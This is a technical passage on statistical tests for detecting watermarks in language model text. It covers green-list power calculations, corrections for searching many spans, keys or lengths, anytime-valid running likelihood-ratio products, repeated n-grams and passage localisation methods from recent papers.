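The power formula needs a value for μ, and Wang and colleagues use the upper limit from evenly spread text. They justify this by treating every possible next-token distribution as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this would typically give the most probable token a probability of about 0.02%. But a single token had a probability above 99% in about 30% of the distributions that Li and colleagues recorded from GPT-3.5-turbo.

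In the January 2023 experiment, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and 200 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted 159.5 green tokens on average, while the formula predicts 176. The predicted surplus over chance is 76 tokens, 28% more than the observed 59.5. Because the required length is inversely proportional to the square of the surplus, a provider relying on the formula would underestimate the length at which the average text reaches the threshold by nearly 40%. If the low sampling temperature strengthened the bias in that experiment, the correct prediction was 189 green tokens and the error was larger.

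The formula does worse with a newer model. For Qwen3-8B with the same settings, Ceppi and Sanchez report an average score that corresponds to about 141 green tokens in 200, a surplus of 41.

Wang and colleagues report close agreement between predicted and measured green rates, with R² values between 0.988 and 0.997. R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line explains. They fitted the line y = kx, where x is the predicted rate, y is the measured rate and k can take any value. If every measured rate were 10% below its prediction, k would be 0.9 and R² would still be 1. R² therefore cannot show that the formula gets the magnitude right, although they say it does.

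A high R² is even easier to achieve because the test varied γ from 0.1 to 0.9, and the green rate rises with γ whether or not the watermark works well. If the true surplus were 30% smaller than predicted for all 27 combinations of γ and δ in the test, the fit would still have an R² of 0.97 or 0.996, depending on how R² is defined for a line through the origin. A provider should measure μ on its own model's output, preferably separately for prose, code and short answers, and use those values in the power formula.

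### Why the recommendations differ

The studies that favour small and large green lists optimised different things:

| Study | Measure of cost | Tokens | Measure of detection | Favoured γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Perplexity under a larger model | 200 | Average z-score | 0.1 |
| Wouters | The model's own log-perplexity | 30 | Power at several false positive rates | Usually 0.1 to 0.2 |
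| Wang and colleagues | Relative entropy | 50 | Power at a 5% false positive rate | The larger of two values |

The choice of how to measure text quality matters most where the model has many equally good options. If all tokens have the same probability, favouring some of them leaves log-perplexity unchanged, however strong the bias. Relative entropy, however, rises from zero to 0.33 per token at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, because the model now picks half of its options less often. A provider that uses log-perplexity can therefore apply a strong bias at these positions without any measured loss of quality, and small green lists give the highest z-scores there. The better measure depends on whether the provider cares more about the fluency of a single text or about preserving the model's full range of answers.

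With a weak bias, the choice of γ hardly matters under relative entropy. Let G be the chance that two independent draws from the model's next-token distribution give different tokens. For small δ, the expected surplus per token is δγ(1−γ)G and the distortion D is δ²γ(1−γ)G/2. Combining them gives

expected z ≈ √(2GTD)

This doesn't contain γ. If the tokens are otherwise independent, the standard deviation of the score is also close to 1, so the power is about the same for every γ.

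A threshold of 4 and a power of 90% require an expected score of about 5.3. In evenly spread text, this takes a distortion of roughly 0.07 per token for 200 tokens and 0.017 for 800. At 800 tokens, the provider could use γ = 0.5 with a bias of 0.37 or γ = 0.25 with a bias of 0.43, with nearly the same distortion and power. The green fraction matters mainly for short texts, which need a strong bias. If half the tokens are predetermined, the bias must be about twice as large to reach the same expected score. For either green fraction, this roughly quadruples the distortion at each of the other tokens and doubles the average over the whole text.

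## Testing many passages, keys or lengths of one text

A p-value is valid only if the operator chose the text, the key and the length before seeing the token colours. A detector that tries many combinations and reports the best one will find low p-values by chance. If m independent tests each have a false positive rate of α, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − (1−α)^m. For 100 tests with α = 1%, this is 63%.

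The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the lowest p-value by m or, equivalently, lowers the threshold from α to α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the correction works no matter how the tests depend on one another.

### Searching for the best passage

In June 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed WinMax to find watermarked passages in longer human-written documents. This detector computes the z-score of every contiguous span of tokens and reports the highest.

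Suppose γ = 0.25 and a document of 1,500 tokens contains a watermarked passage of 150 tokens, half of them green. The passage alone has a z-score of 7.1, but the whole document has an expected z-score of only 2.2, which corresponds to a p-value slightly above 1%.

In unwatermarked text, the highest of all these scores does not follow the standard normal distribution. A document of 1,500 tokens has about 1.1 million spans, and many are short enough to score high by chance. Six green tokens in a row have a z-score of 4.24, and an unwatermarked text of 1,000 tokens has about a 17% chance of containing such a run. Seven green tokens out of eight, or eight out of ten, also exceed a threshold of 4, where the nominal false positive rate is 0.003%.

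A rough calculation gives the typical maximum z-score. A particular span of n tokens has a green share of a with probability about e^(−nD), where D is the relative entropy between a and γ. The span can start at about T places, so such spans usually turn up by chance if nD is no more than ln T. For γ = 0.25, the highest z-scores among them come from spans that are 75% green, and the maximum is about √(2.4 ln T). This is roughly 4.1 for 1,000 tokens and 4.7 for 10,000, so the threshold has to rise with text length.

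Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold by running the search on unwatermarked text. For a 1% false positive rate, the threshold is the value that the highest span score exceeds in 1% of human texts of similar length. Re-scoring with random keys also works if the detector repeats the whole search with every key.

The Bonferroni correction needs no sample, but it is conservative because most spans overlap heavily. In the example, it still gives much stronger evidence than the p-value for the whole document. The exact p-value for 75 green tokens out of 150 is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and multiplying it by 1.1 million gives 5 × 10⁻⁵.

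In the 2023 experiments, the WinMax search became reliable even when only 10% of the text was watermarked. When more of the text was watermarked, it performed about as well as the plain z-score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested whether a text had too many long runs of green tokens, since run lengths in unwatermarked text follow a known geometric distribution. This test was no better than the plain z-score in any setting.

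Searching a text for a passage can also invalidate other claims about the passage found. *Detecting Is Not Counting* (Chen, 2026) studied lower bounds on how many tokens in a passage match the output of a writing assistant. The assistant used the Gumbel-max watermark, which doesn't have green lists. When Chen picked the passage with the highest count in each human-written document, a bound designed for a single passage chosen in advance was too high in 56.4% of documents with one model and 70.8% with another.

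### Several keys

A provider may use a different key for each version of its model, or several keys at once to make the green lists harder to reconstruct. Whoever tests a suspect text then doesn't know which key to use.

One shortcut is to count a token as green if it is green under any of the k keys. An unwatermarked token is red under all of them with probability (1−γ)^k, so the green rate under the null hypothesis rises from γ to

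1 − (1−γ)^k

If a detector counts a token as green when any of five independent keys marks it green, and γ = 0.25 for each key, the chance that a token in human text counts as green is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 0.76. A human text of 200 tokens would then have about 153 green tokens, and its z-score would be about 17 if the detector still used γ = 0.25 in its formula.

Using 0.76 as the green fraction in the formula fixes the false positives, but the test still loses power. Suppose a text was written with one of the five keys and half its tokens are green under that key. About 84% are then green under at least one key, and the expected z-score for 200 tokens is 2.6, compared with 8.2 for a test that uses only the right key. The shortcut needs almost ten times as much text to reach the same score.

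It is much better to test the whole text with each key separately and correct the lowest p-value. Without a correction, testing 1,000 keys at a threshold of z = 4 would falsely flag about 6% of unwatermarked 200-token texts at γ = 0.25. For an overall false-positive rate of 1%, the Bonferroni correction requires an exact p-value of at most 10⁻⁵ for at least one key. That takes 78 green tokens out of 200, compared with 66 when only one key is tested.

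The correction requires little extra text because p-values fall exponentially with length. If half the tokens are green, testing ten times as many keys requires only about 16 more tokens. The same correction applies if the operator tries several tokenizers or context widths, but it has to include every version tried, not only the one reported.

### Checking a text as it grows

A platform may want to label or stop a model's output before it is finished. If it computes z after every token and stops when z crosses a threshold, it is again picking the best of many tests.

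When a text is tested after every token, much of the false positive risk comes early. With γ = 0.25, the probability that an unwatermarked text exceeds z = 4 within its first ten tokens is 0.075%, about 24 times the nominal rate for a single test. After that, under the normal approximation, each doubling of the text's length adds about 1.8 percentage points to the false positive rate at a threshold of 2.33 (nominally 1%), but only 0.02 points at a threshold of 4. An operator who uses the 2.33 threshold and checks at every length from 20 to 1,000 tokens will flag roughly 10% of unwatermarked texts.

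If a detector keeps rechecking an unwatermarked text as it grows, the z-score will eventually cross any fixed threshold. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far random fluctuations stray in the long run. No fixed threshold is therefore valid for unlimited checking, although at z = 4 a crossing becomes nearly certain only at lengths far beyond those of real documents.

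Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, ran several standard detectors for the Gumbel-max watermark after every token of unwatermarked text. The detectors' false positive rates were acceptable at a single fixed length but rose quickly with repeated checking.

### A running product of likelihood ratios

A different test lets the operator check as often as they like. It uses an assumed green rate μ for watermarked text and starts with M = 1. For each new token, the detector multiplies M by μ/γ if the token is green and by (1−μ)/(1−γ) if it is red, so M is the likelihood ratio of all the colours so far. The detector flags the text as soon as M reaches 1/α.

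With γ = 0.25 and an assumed green rate of 0.5, a green token multiplies M by 2 and a red one by 2/3. The test then works as follows:

1. In unwatermarked text, the average factor is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 1, whatever the earlier colours were. The average of M over many unwatermarked texts therefore stays at 1.
2. M resembles the wealth of a gambler who starts with one euro and makes only fair bets. No rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's average wealth above one euro.
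3. Suppose that the gambler stops on reaching 1/α euros. If this happened with a probability greater than α, these wins alone would make the average wealth greater than one euro. The probability of ever reaching 1/α is therefore at most α. This result is called Ville's inequality.
4. In watermarked text with half its tokens green, the logarithm of M grows by 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln(2/3) = 0.144 per token on average.
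5. For α = 10⁻⁵, M has to reach 100,000, whose logarithm is 11.5. At the average growth rate, this takes about 80 tokens.

A z-test at a length fixed in advance needs a score of 4.26 for the same α, which the average text reaches at about 55 tokens. This number is too low because of error in the normal approximation, and an exact binomial p-value takes about 67 tokens to fall to 10⁻⁵. A test that allows checking at any time therefore needs about 13 more tokens than the exact fixed-length test in this example.

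The text stays flagged even if M falls later, because Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever reaching the threshold. The operator may also continue an inconclusive test, for example when a user supplies another page of the same document. With an ordinary p-value, the operator can do this only if they planned the extension in advance.

### Guessing the green rate

The false positive guarantee holds for any assumed μ, but power depends on how close μ is to the actual green fraction of the watermarked text. With the factors 2 and 2/3, M tends to grow only if more than 37% of the tokens are green. The table shows how many tokens the average text needs for detection at γ = 0.25 and α = 10⁻⁵. The last column uses the normal approximation.

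| Actual green rate | Product assuming 50% | Product assuming the actual rate | z-score at a fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | M tends to shrink | 465 | 341 |
| 40% | 339 | 213 | 152 |
| 50% | 80 | 80 | 55 |
| 60% | 45 | 42 | 28 |

If 35% of a text's tokens are green, the first version of the test becomes less likely to succeed as the text gets longer, even though the z-score keeps rising. One solution is to compute two products, one assuming a green rate of 35% and the other 50%, and average them. The average of two fair bets is also a fair bet, so the threshold is still 1/α. The average is at least half the larger product, so the required length rises only from 80 to 85 tokens at a green rate of 50%, and from 465 to 493 at 35%.

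The same method works for several keys. If the operator averages the products for 1,000 keys, the right key's product may need to be up to 1,000 times as large as with one key to reach the threshold. This raises the evidence required by about as much as the Bonferroni correction does.

Alternatively, the detector can estimate the green rate as it goes. Su and colleagues write each factor as 1 − λ + λg, where g is a score that averages 1 in unwatermarked text and λ is the size of the bet. For a green list, a suitable g is 1/γ for a green token and 0 for a red one. With γ = 0.25, λ = 1/3 gives the factors 2 and 2/3. The detector may choose a new λ for each token based on the colours so far, but it must do so before checking that token's colour.

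### Which watermarks the results cover

Recent work on such tests mostly concerns the Gumbel-max watermark, which gives every candidate token a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. The chosen token's number tends to be high if the text is watermarked. Su and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every admissible and unbiased test that is valid at any time has the form of a running product like the one above. Their proof assumes scores with a continuous distribution, so it doesn't directly cover green and red tokens. The false positive guarantee for a green list follows from the short argument about fair bets alone.

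In 500 trials with text from OPT-1.3B, the running-product tests had roughly the same power as detectors designed for one fixed length. Some fixed-length detectors did better, but the running-product tests sometimes beat them at a low temperature. An adaptive bet can shrink where tokens are nearly certain and provide little evidence.

In *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026) also work out their test only for Gumbel-max. They convert each token's number into a score Z that is exponentially distributed in unwatermarked text, and multiply the running product by (1−λ)e^(λZ). They emphasise that the detector doesn't have to store earlier scores. This matters little for a green list, where the product can be computed from K and T alone.

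*Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) tests for a Gumbel-max watermark of uncertain strength by averaging the likelihood over many possible next-token distributions. In simulations, its miss rate was at most 0.8 percentage points above that of the best test for each setting, while a simpler average was up to 9.6 points above. The exact formula remains valid whenever testing stops, but Ma doesn't claim a certified guarantee for the software version, which interpolates between precomputed values.

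In *Towards Anytime-Valid Statistical Watermarking*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead design a new watermark together with its test. Their method relies on an "anchor" distribution that approximates the model's own, and Luo and colleagues point out that its performance depends heavily on the choice of anchor. In *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, Lattimore (2026) derives a more efficient Gumbel-max test for a known text length, and mentions anytime-valid tests as a way to avoid having to know the length.

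None of these papers tests a running product on green-list text. The lengths calculated above therefore depend on the assumption that tokens are independent and the green rate is constant.

### Repeated n-grams

Ville's inequality requires each new token to multiply M by 1 on average, given everything the detector has already seen. A repeated n-gram violates this because its colour is already known. If it was green the first time, it multiplies M by 2 every time it recurs.

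Suppose h = 1 and a document begins with 18 identical dots, each a separate token. The detector scores the same pair 17 times. The pair has a 25% chance of being green, and if it is, M rises to 2¹⁷ = 131,072, above the threshold for α = 10⁻⁵. The false positive rate for this document is therefore at least 25% instead of 0.001%.

The detector can count each n-gram only once by leaving M unchanged when an n-gram recurs. This restores the guarantee on average over keys, as it does for the binomial test.

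Ma likewise warns that repeated contexts can invalidate the test for Gumbel-max. Chen uses a stricter rule and scores a token only if its context occurs exactly once in the text. This rule requires the finished document, because a context that has occurred only once so far in a stream may occur again later.

### Finding passages with running products

A detector can also use running products to search for a watermarked passage by starting a new product at every token. A text with T scored tokens has T possible starting points, so if each product has to reach T/α instead of 1/α, Ville's inequality limits the false positive rate to α/T for each starting point and therefore to α for all of them together. Testing every possible end point needs no further correction, because the inequality holds wherever each product stops.

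For 1,000 tokens and an overall false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 100,000, the same as in the worked example. A passage with half its tokens green therefore has to be about 80 tokens long to reach it, wherever it is in the text. Correcting for all 500,500 spans separately would require at least one span to have a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁸ or less.

The detector can store only the largest of the 1,000 products by resetting M to 1 whenever it falls below 1, because a product that starts at the next token is then larger than all the earlier ones.

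Chen's method, CountScan, uses the same threshold of T/α and adds a lower bound on the number of matching tokens in each passage. It removes the tokens with the most evidence one by one until the remaining evidence falls below the threshold. Suppose the logarithm of a passage's product is 20, the logarithm of the threshold is 11.5, and the strongest tokens contribute 0.6 each. The detector has to remove 15 of them, so at least 15 tokens in the passage match the assistant's output.

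The bounds hold for all passages at once, so an auditor can read the document first and choose a passage afterwards. In the check on human documents, where the ordinary bound often failed, CountScan's bound was too high in at most 0.2% of documents. Covering every passage lowered the certified count by 11 to 13 tokens in blocks of 128 to 512 tokens. Chen proves the bounds only for Gumbel-max and notes that green lists need their own calibration.

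*Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization* (Wang, Ma and Ma, 2026) divides a document into blocks and calculates a separate product for each. Its method, BELL, limits the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of tokens reported as watermarked that are actually unwatermarked. This is more lenient than avoiding any false report, so BELL can report weaker blocks if several others are strong.

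For a document of 1,000 tokens in ten equal blocks, with a limit of 5%, BELL ranks the blocks by their products. To report only the top block, it requires a product of at least 1,000/(0.05 × 100) = 200. To report the top three, it requires the third-highest product to be at least 1,000/(0.05 × 300) ≈ 67. The guarantee holds however the blocks depend on one another, as long as the product for each unwatermarked block averages at most 1.

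BELL also saves computation by scoring a few tokens in every block and then concentrating on the promising blocks. In one experiment with an unbiased watermark, it found 90% of the watermarked text after scoring 23% of the tokens, while an earlier method had to score about 90%. The paper describes how to convert the signals of three kinds of watermark, including SynthID-Text, but not green lists. Looking up a token's colour takes so little computation that a green-list detector would gain little from scoring fewer tokens, but it could use BELL's rule to decide which blocks to report.
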